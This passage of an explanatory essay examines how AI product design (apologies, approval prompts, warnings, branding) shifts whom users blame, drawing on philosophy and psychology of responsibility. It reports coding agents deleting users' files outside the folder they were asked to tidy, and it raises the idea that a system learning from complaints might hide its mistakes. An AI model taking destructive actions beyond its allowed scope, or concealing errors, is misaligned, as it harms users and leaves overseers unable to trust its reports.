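# The ethics of designing AI to influence whom users blame

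## How people assign blame and how a product's design can shift it

Blame steering is the deliberate use of a product's design to change whom users blame when something goes wrong, or how much. The issue arises with AI systems because several parties usually contribute to the harm such a system causes, and users see the screen but very little of those parties. The system may apologise in the first person, show a bare error code, or remind the user that they clicked "approve", and each of these can lead the user to blame a different party. Whether designers may use that influence, and in which direction, is an ethical question that depends partly on psychology (whether the influence works) and partly on law (who has to pay regardless).

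### Blame, responsibility and liability

Blaming someone, in the sense used here, means responding negatively to them on moral grounds for a wrong or a harm. People also use the word in a purely causal sense, as when they say the cat is to blame for the broken vase and mean only that the cat knocked it over. Philosophers mostly set this causal use aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), but disagree about what the moral response consists of. Some take it to be a judgment, for instance that the other person showed ill will. Others take it to be an emotion such as resentment, a judgment together with a desire that the person had acted differently, or a change in how one is prepared to treat them. The disagreement matters for design because a chatbot's warm apology might end a user's resentment but leave intact the judgment that somebody did wrong. That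 user would have stopped blaming according to an emotional theory, but not according to a judgment theory.

To be responsible for an outcome is to be the one others can rightly ask to answer for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for an injury its product caused even if nobody shows that the manufacturer was at fault. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that writers on computing often confuse responsibility with liability. It helps to separate three questions: whom people blame, whom they ought to blame, and who must pay. An experiment may show that people blame a talking car, but that doesn't mean they ought to, and the car cannot pay.

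Five parties can end up with the blame:

- the system itself;
- the developer, the organisation that builds the system or the model inside it;
- the operator, the organisation that puts the system into service (some writers say "deployer");
- the user, or a human supervisor, meaning a person whose job is to watch the system, approve its actions or take over;
- the victim.

An AI system's developer and operator are often different companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with mock jurors, gives the example of Bing, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper also notes that an AI system is not a legal person under American law, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. People also blame victims, and *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that such cases may not fit the standard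 psychological models at all.

### The Path Model of Blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how ordinary people decide who is to blame for a bad event. Its Path Model of Blame has two branches, and an observer moves through it roughly as follows.

1. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm, such as a dented car or a lost file.
2. The observer asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused the event. If no agent did, the observer may feel angry or sad, but blame has no target.
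3. If an agent did cause it, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence can bring blame close to nothing, while a selfish or vengeful motive raises it.
5. For an unintentional one, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and also the capacity to prevent it. Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Blame follows only if the observer takes the obligation and the capacity to be there.

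People do not always work through every step. Those who hear of a school shooting conclude at once that someone caused the harm, intended it and had no good reason for it. Companies usually do not intend the harm their AI products cause, so most of the dispute is about who was obliged to prevent it and who could have.

Obligation depends heavily on role. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people blamed those higher up a hierarchy more for bad outcomes because they thought higher rank carried a stronger duty to prevent them. Capacity depends on which alternatives come to mind. In one experiment they describe, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. Victims of assaults and serious accidents also often blame themselves because they believe they could have prevented what happened.

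Another experiment tested how people assign blame when a second person contributes to a harm. In the scenario, a prankster hides someone's ring in a shampoo bottle. When the prankster accidentally let the ring slip down the drain, participants rated the prankster's blame at 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. The rating was 5.6 when a second person deliberately flushed the ring away, and 7.2 when the second person did so accidentally and the prankster could have foreseen it. The experiment did not test whether this pattern extends to machines. If it does, users would leave most of the blame with the company when they see a foreseeable malfunction, but would blame it less when the product seems to act on its own intentions. A developer could therefore benefit from making a product seem to have intentions.

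The model predicts whether blame rises or falls, but not by how much. Its proponents accept that people ignore information, make false assumptions and sometimes blame for strategic reasons. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replies that blame and judgments about causes may repeatedly shape each other. The model also describes only how people assign blame and leaves open whom they ought to blame.

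### Seeing a mind in the machine

People consider blaming an AI system only if they treat it as an agent. Malle and colleagues hold that an agent fit for blame must be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people do not blame infants. Philosophers dispute whether any AI system meets that standard, but a system only has to seem to meet it for people to consider blaming it.

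Psychologists call that impression mind perception and usually divide it into two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger or joy. The division goes back to a 2007 paper in *Science*. It may be too simple, since a later paper (abstract reprinted in MindBlog, 2017) found three components (body, heart and mind), each mixing some agency with some experience. Agency probably matters more for blame because it concerns whether the system could intend or prevent an act. Experience matters when a system apologises, because regret is a feeling.

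Design strengthens both impressions. People assign moral responsibility more readily to machines with humanlike bodies, faces and voices than to software alone, according to HealthExec's *The blame game*, a summary of a paper by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues. Bigman and colleagues also noted that manufacturers could use this tendency to shift blame for their products' mistakes onto the machines.

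People can blame a computer even if it has no face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists several reasons. The computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, while the people who made it are far away. It does work that a human once had to answer for. And once people have blamed the computer, they see no need to investigate anyone else.

### Which design feature acts on which step

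According to Malle and colleagues, a person accused of doing something wrong can deny or revise any piece of information that goes into a blame judgment. A driver who has hit the car alongside may say that it was in a blind spot, that he didn't mean to hit it, or that he was avoiding a child in the crosswalk. Each reply disputes a different step in the judgment. A product designer can do something similar in advance, and for every user at once.

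| Design feature | Step it acts on | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A name, a voice, "I" | Cause and intention | The system itself did this, perhaps on purpose |
| An approval button | The user's capacity to prevent | I could have stopped it |
| A warning | The user's obligation to prevent | I was supposed to take care |
| An explanation | Foreseeability | Somebody could have seen this coming |
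| A company's name and logo | Cause | A company did this through its product |

The last column holds predictions from the Path Model, and measured effects could differ.

An approval button makes a precaution visible, like the seat belt in the driving experiment, and it also leaves a record. Malle and colleagues argue that people who blame others in public must be able to give grounds that the community can check. A log entry showing that the user clicked "approve" looks like excellent grounds, but it does not establish whether the user could tell what the action would do.

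Warnings mainly affect a user's obligations, because knowing about a risk can create a duty to guard against it. A user who had no particular reason to keep backups has one after reading "this agent can make mistakes". The warning also weakens the excuse "I had no idea this could happen".

The timing of an explanation determines whose foresight is at issue. If the system lists the files it is about to delete, the user can foresee the loss. If it explains afterwards that it followed a shortcut out of the folder, the user is likely to ask why the developer did not foresee that. Branding determines which organisations the user knows about, so a customer who sees only the operator's logo may never learn that a separate developer exists.

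### One accident, four messages

Suppose a customer of a web-hosting company asks the company's coding agent to tidy a test folder. The hosting company is the operator, the AI laboratory that built the underlying model is the developer, and the customer is both user and victim. The agent asks permission to "clean up test files", and the customer clicks "approve". The agent then follows a shortcut out of the folder and deletes the customer's real files. The screen could now show any of four messages.

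The message "I'm sorry, I made a mistake" directs blame at the system. "I" identifies the system as the cause, "mistake" rules out intention, and "sorry" suggests that the system knows it broke a norm and feels bad about it. The customer may blame the system and then forgive it, without thinking about either company. Malle and colleagues place apology after blame, with remorse and restitution, as part of repairing a relationship. The system can produce the words of an apology, but somebody else has to provide any restitution.

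The message "An error occurred" does not identify who was responsible. A customer who sees it may be angry and have no one to blame, or may guess who was at fault, since people look hard for the meaning of bad events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, the computing ethicist Donald Gotterbarn had a different objection to this kind of wording. He argued that using terms such as "computer error" instead of "programmer error" discourages people from seeing the errors as their own and so from preventing more of them.

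The message "You approved this action" is true, but it blames the customer in a misleading way. It implies that the customer helped cause what happened and could have prevented it. It omits that the customer approved the cleaning of a test folder and that the prompt never mentioned anything outside that folder, which casts doubt on whether the customer could have prevented it.

The remaining option is a notice that the agent deleted files outside the folder the customer chose, with the names of the company that runs the agent and the company that built the model, and details of where to complain. This directs the customer to two organisations with obvious duties and the means to prevent such errors. It does not establish which of them was at fault, or whether the customer contributed, but it gives the customer someone to talk to. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame addressed to the offender,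 who can answer, explain and make amends, from complaints to third parties, which are unlikely to reform anyone.

In September 2026 Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, deleted about 48,000 of a programmer's files and announced "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The programmer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). But 614 folders in the test area were pointers to the working files, and the agent followed them during a clean-up. When the programmer posted the story on Reddit, a bot that summarised the replies said readers unanimously thought the programmer had neglected basic development practices. Readers blamed the user even though the agent had accepted the blame. This is one thread, among people who know a lot about backups, but it is a reason not to assume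 that users accept whatever account the system offers.

In November Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and told him it had done so "through my own carelessness". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Baude later recovered the files from Dropbox. Claude admitted more by saying "carelessness" than it would have by saying "mistake", because in the Path Model's terms carelessness implies that the system had a duty to take care and was able to.

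### Steering, side effects and the total amount of blame

Many features that shift blame have another purpose. Companies add approval prompts to prevent bad actions, and human voices because customers find them pleasant. Any resulting shift in blame is a side effect. It becomes blame steering when a designer chooses the feature to shift blame, or learns of the shift and keeps the feature for that reason. Users can rarely tell from the screen whether the shift is deliberate. One clue is whether an approval prompt gives them enough information to make a real decision, since a prompt meant for safety is of little use without it.

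Increasing the blame on one party need not reduce the blame on others. The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, pointed out that one person's being responsible does not entail that others are not. An apology from a coding agent might therefore add blame for the system and leave the operator's unchanged, or it might shift blame from the operator to the system. An experiment can distinguish these effects if participants rate each party's blame separately, but not if they must divide 100 per cent among the parties.

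A responsibility gap, an idea from Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, occurs when an autonomous system causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Elish, who coined the term, writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

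There are four main positions on what designers should do. The first is that products should direct blame away from the machine and towards the people and companies behind it. The second is that AI systems should be allowed to accept some of the blame. The third is that designs should reduce blame, whoever the target. The fourth is that designs should make blame match actual fault, even when the fault is the user's.

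## The case for designs that point blame at people and companies

People who want products to direct blame away from the machine argue from the purpose of blame. People who complain about a harm usually want an explanation and some kind of repair. The companies that build and run AI systems can provide both, and courts, regulators and customers can put pressure on them if they refuse. An interface that invites users to blame the system directs their complaints at something that cannot pay compensation or be penalised. On this view, designers should never suggest that a machine can answer for harm, and should show users which people and organisations can.

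The argument depends on the claims that people blame computers and that the people behind the computers are held less responsible as a result. Some evidence supports the first claim, but the second is much less certain.

### Interviews with computer science students

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, asked whether people mean it when they blame the computer. They interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates at a Californian university for 90 minutes each. The students knew how software works, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their answers. In one scenario, a computer error led a radiation machine to give a cancer patient too high a dose. In the other, an error led a hiring system to reject a qualified applicant. Each scenario had one version with no human involved, one in which a low-ranking person, such as a hospital orderly, ran the system, and one in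 which a senior expert, such as the attending physician, oversaw it.

Of the 29 students, 79% thought computers could make decisions, 45% thought they could have intentions, and 83% thought at least one of these. About 21%, or six students, consistently blamed the computer for the error. The rank of the person in charge made no significant difference to this, but with so few students, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

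The students who blamed the computer may have meant only that it was a cause of what happened. When they blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events. When they blamed people, 80% of their justifications referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Friedman and Millett also do not report whether the students who blamed the computer placed less blame on its designer, its operator or the organisation's administrators.

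Because people tend to treat computers socially, Friedman and Millett advised designers to use the system itself to tell users that people, not the computer, are responsible for the consequences of using it. They did not test such a message. Some other researchers at the time wanted designers to exploit the social habit instead.

Friedman and Peter Kahn had already argued in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992) that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack intentions. They criticised anthropomorphic interfaces, which present a program as if it had wishes and purposes of its own. They also criticised delegation that leaves people with mechanical tasks and little idea of the overall effect of their actions. A clerk who only presses "next" may stop feeling responsible for the outcome even if the software has no name or face, so removing human-like features solves only part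 of the problem.

### The computer as scapegoat

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates them. "Many hands" is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. "Bugs" is the excuse that software errors are unavoidable. "Computer as scapegoat" means shifting blame to computers as if they were moral actors. "Ownership without liability" means that software companies own their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of service.

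The barriers reinforce one another. After a radiation overdose, a patient might face a manufacturer, a software contractor and a hospital, each with a partial excuse. Blaming the machine is tempting because it ends a tiring search for who is responsible. An interface can weaken or strengthen that temptation, and it can ease the problem of many hands by listing the organisations involved, but it cannot change the terms of service. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Nissenbaum was concerned with who must answer, and a hospital's insurer could compensate the patient without anyone explaining what went wrong.

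### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics. The participants drafted five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*. They took Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as their foil. Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave, whereas the Principles address the people who design, sell and use them. The rules that matter most for blame are these:

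- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents.
- Designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group found the deception rule the hardest to phrase. Its example was a robot toy whose owner has grown attached to it and whose manufacturer then claims it has needs that cost money. Under the rule, a robot may give an impression of intelligence as long as people can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. A chatbot that is clearly labeled as AI but apologizes tearfully might well comply, so people who would ban the apology want a stricter rule than the one in the Principles.

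For their rule on legal responsibility, Boden and colleagues thought robots should be treated more like cars than pets. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but not for each dog or cat. They suggested either a register or a searchable online licence for every robot, naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. This would help an injured person start finding out who was responsible, though the designer and user could still share the fault.

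Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped draft the Principles, explained the reasoning behind them in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She recalled that the research council wanted reassuring messages about safety because it feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants themselves insisted that robots are not responsible parties and that users should not be deceived. They worried that companies and governments could exploit people's eagerness to identify with machines and set robots up as the responsible parties. Bryson wrote that if a car smashes into your house, you can trace the owner through the number plate even if the car is empty, and that the same should be true of a robot.

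A weakness of the analogy is that a number plate identifies the car's keeper, not the company that made the brakes. The keeper of a household robot is the user, who may have had no say in how it behaves, so the online licence with both names on it is the better of the two proposals. Somebody can also be responsible for a malfunction even if everyone took proper care, so Boden and colleagues are wrong to conclude that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame".

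### Anthropomorphism and corporate excuses

The argument now also applies to language models, since a chatbot can talk like a person without having a body. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, treats attributing human traits to AI as a fallacy that also affects moral reasoning. Users who think a system has a mind will think it can act intentionally and can therefore be blamed. Placani argues that they are mistaken because current systems have no mind or intentions. Blaming the system is also futile because it does not understand the blame. Users who blame it may overlook owners, developers and governments, which have their own duties.

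Placani adds that the fallacy makes the reasoning faulty, but the verdict may still be right. She also claims only that blaming the machine *can* absolve others. Ladd's point implies that a user may be angry with both the chatbot and the company.

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr puts more weight on motive. The people who build these tools have their own interests, often corporate ones, and can dodge responsibility more easily the more the public humanises the tools. Wasserziehr knows of no tradition of calling industrial machines "strong", though they lift far more than we can, but expects that this would change if humanoid robots replaced them. If so, whether people humanise a machine depends more on its appearance than on its abilities.

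Bryson makes a similar complaint about academics in *Piercing the AI veil* (2025), where she objects to discussions of responsibility gaps that treat AI like "a new disease or species" whose effects we have to discover. She argues that people choose how to design AI, and that some use it to avoid responsibility. In 2017, she and two co-authors warned that an AI system with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company", meaning a company that exists mainly to shield the people behind it.

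*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 overview by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, lists distorted responsibility among 21 concerns. It gives the example of people who talk about a self-driving car's poor judgment after a crash when the responsibility lies with the developers, the company or the operators. Inside organisations, the phrase "the AI decided" can hide the decisions of the people who bought, configured and deployed the system. The overview also cites an experiment by Petersen and Almor that directly supports the idea that wording moves blame. Describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. But Freire and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed manipulated human-like framing directly, so its effect is hard to estimate.

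### What a designer would have to do

The position leads to fairly concrete instructions.

- Use verbs that suit a machine. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), which is mainly about the wording of laws, recommends "classify", "score" and "rank". It would keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects.
- Name the companies and state what each one controls. Brookings would replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor runs the face-matching software, which developer trained it and what thresholds apply.
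- Leave remorse to the company. A system can report an error and start a refund, but "I feel terrible about this" presents it as a party with a conscience.
- Drop human-like features that the job does not need. Freire and colleagues would judge this by context, because a friendly persona that helps in a low-stakes service may be risky in medicine or therapy.
- Be wary of selling the product as a colleague. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Bryson question the term "co-worker" in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023).

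Suppose a bank's chat assistant turns down a loan application with the words "I'm so sorry, but I've decided I can't approve this." A designer who wanted to direct blame at people and companies would instead have the screen state that the bank declined the application, that it relied on a score from another company's software, and that the bank sets the minimum score. The screen would then give a phone number for appeals.

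It is less clear how much each change achieves. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Cohn and colleagues in which replacing "the system" with "I" did not make the system seem more human overall. In another, by Araujo, a chatbot with a human name, informal language and conversational cues did seem more human, but the experiment could not separate the effects of the three. A ban on "I" might therefore accomplish little by itself. Technical knowledge also does not reliably stop people from seeing these systems as human-like. Students who took week-long programming workshops on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa thought it more intelligent and felt closer to it afterwards.

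Designers may be able to point users to the people behind a robot while keeping it human-like. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, describes a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent helped people understand it better and strengthened their sense that humans controlled it, but did not make it seem less human-like. The result is preliminary, and it concerns perceived control, which might or might not carry over to blame.

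### When the blame lands on the nearest employee

A user who learns to blame people may blame whichever person is closest. In the radiation scenario, that could be the orderly at the controls, who neither wrote the software nor chose to buy it. Elish's moral crumple zones are cases of this kind, and in some experiments people who work with an AI system get more blame than people who work without one. Wording that presents the AI as a tool could make this worse, because when a tool such as a hammer injures someone, we ask who was holding it.

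Companies have an interest in that reading. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* uses companion apps as an example. Character.ai reminds users that its AI is not a real person, and Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Both messages describe the machine accurately, as the Principles require, but they also shift accountability from the design of the apps to users.

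Defenders of the position can reply that it was always about the people with control. They want the screen to name an organisation and describe its choices. A clerk's name after "reviewed by" would not be enough. Friedman and Millett's interviews give some reason to think this information would help. When students declined to blame a person, 41% of their justifications were that the person had deferred to an authority, for instance out of habit or because the authority had more power or knowledge. People who would excuse an orderly for that reason need to know that the orderly could not change the dose.

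This reply answers crude versions of the objection, but two difficulties remain. The first is that control may be hard to trace. The philosopher Paula Boddington, in a commentary summarised on the University of Oxford's *Principles of robotics* page, observes that a robot's exact task within a complex system of agency may be hard to identify. The second is that whoever writes the notice can use it to shift blame. An operator that designs its own interface can put the developer's name in large type and its own in the small print, or name a supervisor and leave out both companies. A rule that tells designers to point at people does not prevent this, which is one reason to want laws that name the responsible party.

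### Whether "just a tool" is still accurate

The 2010 group called robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* raises the concern that the Principles suit present technology better than what may come later. Coding agents make that concern more pressing. Claude Code, for example, followed pointers to the programmer's working files without being told to. Calling such a system a tool could lead users to expect it to act only as directed, which would give them little reason to keep backups.

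Freire and colleagues propose replacing "tool" with "agentic tool", meaning a system that can pursue specified goals and act with some autonomy, but whose objectives, constraints and conditions of use still depend on human choices. The term keeps the warning and leaves responsibility with people. Bryson anticipated the difficulty in 2016, writing that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, telling users about that changed nature would still satisfy the transparency rule. The position therefore does not depend much on the word "tool".

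Another reply is that "autonomous" has two meanings. According to an article on AIhub, moral philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational agent's capacity to act on principles it has reflectively endorsed, which no current AI system has. A company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature" exploits this ambiguity and draws attention away from its own decisions about training, permissions and deployment. In the case of the deleted files, either someone at the company or the user had decided what the agent could delete without asking, however many steps the agent planned for itself.

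These replies defend the position for today's systems, where a user with a complaint still needs the name of a company, but they don't establish that machines could never answer for harm. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with group agents such as companies, and argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers the liability, or both. The legal scholar Antonia Waltermann rejects the shell-company worry, calling it a misconception that AI systems should not be held legally responsible because others could then hide behind them. Ordinary companies offer some support to both sides, since people do hide behind them but courts sometimes hold the owners liable anyway. Whether a legally responsible machine would shelter its maker therefore depends on the rules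 attached to that responsibility.

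## The case for AI systems that accept some of the blame

Several philosophers doubt that a person or company always deserves the blame when a machine that learns causes harm, because such a machine can cause harm that nobody could foresee or control. If they are right, designs that direct blame at people and companies, such as a notice naming the developer, may sometimes blame an innocent party. Some therefore argue that AI systems should accept some of the blame. They also argue that blaming a machine can do some good even when a human is at fault.

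### Harm that nobody controlled

Andreas Matthias based the argument of *The responsibility gap* on the idea that responsibility requires control. It runs as follows.

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual settles who has control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it answers for the fire, since everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer answers.
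3. A machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules it acts on. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and neither can the person using it.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the software will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. These machines learn by trial and error where they work, so Matthias regards some errors as a condition of their learning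 and not as product flaws.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argues that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. But the people who designed or programmed the weapon built it to make its own choices, the officer who ordered its use does not control those choices, and nobody can punish the weapon itself. Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to deploy such weapons, and he does not suggest blaming them instead.

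John Danaher's "retribution gap" arises when people want to see someone punished for a grave harm, but a robot caused it and nobody is a fitting target. People look to the law to manage their desire for punishment and may lose trust in it when this happens, according to Gogoshin's (2024) account of the argument in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. Peter Königs replies that sanctions can satisfy the desire for justice even if their only purpose is to prevent future harm. A regulator could, for instance, withdraw a robot's licence. Whether or not Königs is right, a machine that accepts blame would do little to close Danaher's gap, because people who want retribution want the guilty party to suffer.

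### Whether the gap exists

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson is the best-known defender of the view that people create responsibility gaps by their own decisions. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) sets out the reasoning. People may be unable to predict exactly what a learning system will do, but they decide how reliable it must be before they release it. If they release a system that nobody can fairly answer for, they have chosen to trust the algorithm and do without any practice of assigning responsibility. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls that "a different point", but the executive's employer would probably raise it.

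According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk. Neither standard requires them to have predicted the particular accident. The robot dog's engineers did not need to foresee galloping to realise that a robot which can change its gait might hit a toddler, and they could have capped its speed.

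Other critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any gap exists. But he has also argued that AI systems can themselves be blameworthy in one sense, and has proposed building systems that can tell users why they behaved as they did. According to Gogoshin, Königs accepts that gaps exist but thinks they are harmless. Gogoshin also assumes that they exist, but holds that AI did not create the problem and that philosophers overrate the practices it supposedly threatens.

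Negligence and recklessness probably cover most commercial products, since some company decided what the product could do and how much to test it. That leaves cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something terrible. Nobody knows how common these cases are, and a company that has caused harm has an incentive to say that its own is one of them.

### What blame can do when its target is a machine

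Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, offer an argument that would hold even if there were no gaps. They hold that blame has several good effects, which they call its functions, and that if blaming a new kind of target would still produce enough of them, we have some reason to do so. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense borrowed from Christian List, in which an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. They think many existing systems qualify.

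They reject retribution as a function of blame because they do not believe that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm a machine anyway. Current systems plausibly feel no pain, there is little reason to think they want to avoid blame, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to have interests.

Blame can also change the future behaviour of whoever receives it. A machine could register people's complaints and alert a human supervisor, who would judge whether the complaints were fair and adjust the machine's priorities. Or it could learn directly from blame, after training on a large database of examples. Altehenger and Menges think this might even work better than blaming people, who often fail to act on what they have learned or start blaming someone else. But a system that learns from users' anger might learn to avoid the anger, for instance by hiding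 its mistakes while continuing to make them.

Blame often starts a conversation about what went wrong and why it mattered. If you tell a friend that her joke was cruel, she can explain herself, learn how it felt, and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current AI systems, including chatbots, can take part in such a conversation, because they cannot explain or justify how they reached a decision. Claude told William Baude that it had deleted his notes through carelessness, which sounds like part of such a conversation, but it is hard to know whether "carelessness" described the cause. People can still talk to each other about what a machine did, just as we discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, which helps us recognise moral reasons today.

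Protest does not require an answer either. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who blame the car make clear, to themselves and to others, that this is unacceptable. People also protest against dictators who will never hear of the protest.

People also show others what they stand for when they blame someone. Someone who objects angrily to a racist joke shows solidarity with its target and reveals something about their own character. Because such reactions are often nearly automatic, they are hard to fake, and bystanders can learn from them. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who complained about the robot would send the same signals.

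The last function comes from the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who holds that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which a butler has to draw up the staff plan. If he grew careless, his employer would give the job to someone else. If an AI system did the job and began to neglect it to search the internet for deals, the household would stop relying on the system too. Altehenger and Menges also mention donors who might give less to Greenpeace after one of its activists parachuted into a football stadium and injured two spectators. This part of the argument is the least convincing, because people also stop buying a brand of tyre that keeps bursting, and few would call that blame.

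Blaming a machine can serve as protest or signalling because neither requires the machine to do anything. A pedestrian can protest against a car that can't detect the complaint or reply to it. These functions therefore give designers no reason to make a system respond to blame, let alone invite it. Only behaviour change and two-way conversation require the system to take part, and Altehenger and Menges say both depend on further progress in engineering.

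### A reason that other reasons can outweigh

Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. They also distinguish between whether it makes sense to blame a system and whether the system deserves the blame. Blaming an innocent person is usually unfair because blame hurts. If blame cannot hurt a machine, that objection does not apply, and it might make sense to blame a car that does not deserve it.

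One worry is that people who blame the machine will let its designer or manufacturer off too easily. Altehenger and Menges call this "a valid worry" and make three replies. First, their claim allows that people should sometimes blame only the company. Second, sometimes no human is blameworthy, so there is nobody to let off. Third, even when a human is at fault, it may sometimes be worth blaming the machine because the culprit is absent and someone needs to respond on the spot. For example, a bystander who sees a robot humiliate a customer may have no other way to show the customer support at that moment.

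The reply about absent culprits works for the bystander, but not for a company that writes its product's messages in advance. The company can always make itself available by including its name and a phone number. If users cannot find the culprit, that is often because the company chose to leave those details out.

### Whether a machine can deserve blame

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems deserve blame in one limited sense, which philosophers call attributability. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct expresses something bad about it, so that a negative moral assessment of the agent is correct. For example, treading on your foot shows that someone is cruel if they did it because they wanted to hurt you, but it shows nothing about them if they were pushed.

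The paper compares two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. On a dark and narrow street he finds a man lying in the road, works out that stopping would delay him and that nobody will find out, and drives over him. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, has the same goal, makes the same calculation and does the same thing. We would call Travis ruthless. If that is because he doesn't care whether the man lives, then Tesber seems ruthless too.

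One objection is that a car can be "indifferent" only as a figure of speech. Altehenger and colleagues answer it with a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder explain such desires by how a learner responds to reward. A man dancing with a partner wants her to smile if seeing the smile tends to strengthen whatever he did just before. A taxi trained by reinforcement learning could want profit in the same way. On some other theories, a desire requires feelings, which leaves open whether a machine can have desires.

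The lack of a desire must also explain what the agent did. A lack of rain explains a failed harvest because rain could easily have fallen. The absence of aliens granting eternal life does not explain someone's death, because their arrival was never a realistic possibility. Tesber lacks a desire to avoid killing people, but could easily have had one. A toddler or a dog could not have had such a sophisticated desire, so under this theory they are not to blame.

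This step weakens the case for directing blame at the machine. Tesber could easily have had the desire because, as Altehenger and colleagues say, its designers could have implanted it. So the fact that makes the taxi blameworthy also directs attention to the designers, who left the desire out. Altehenger and colleagues say their argument is compatible with blaming the designers or users as well.

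Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot is not responsible for acting on goals its engineers gave it, just as people are not responsible for wrongs they were manipulated into doing. Altehenger and colleagues respond that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. This is a good answer if blame is only an assessment of what the agent is like. But being blameworthy in this sense does not mean that the agent deserves punishment or has to explain itself, so it gives Tesber's manufacturer no reason to make the taxi apologise.

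### Giving the machine something to pay with

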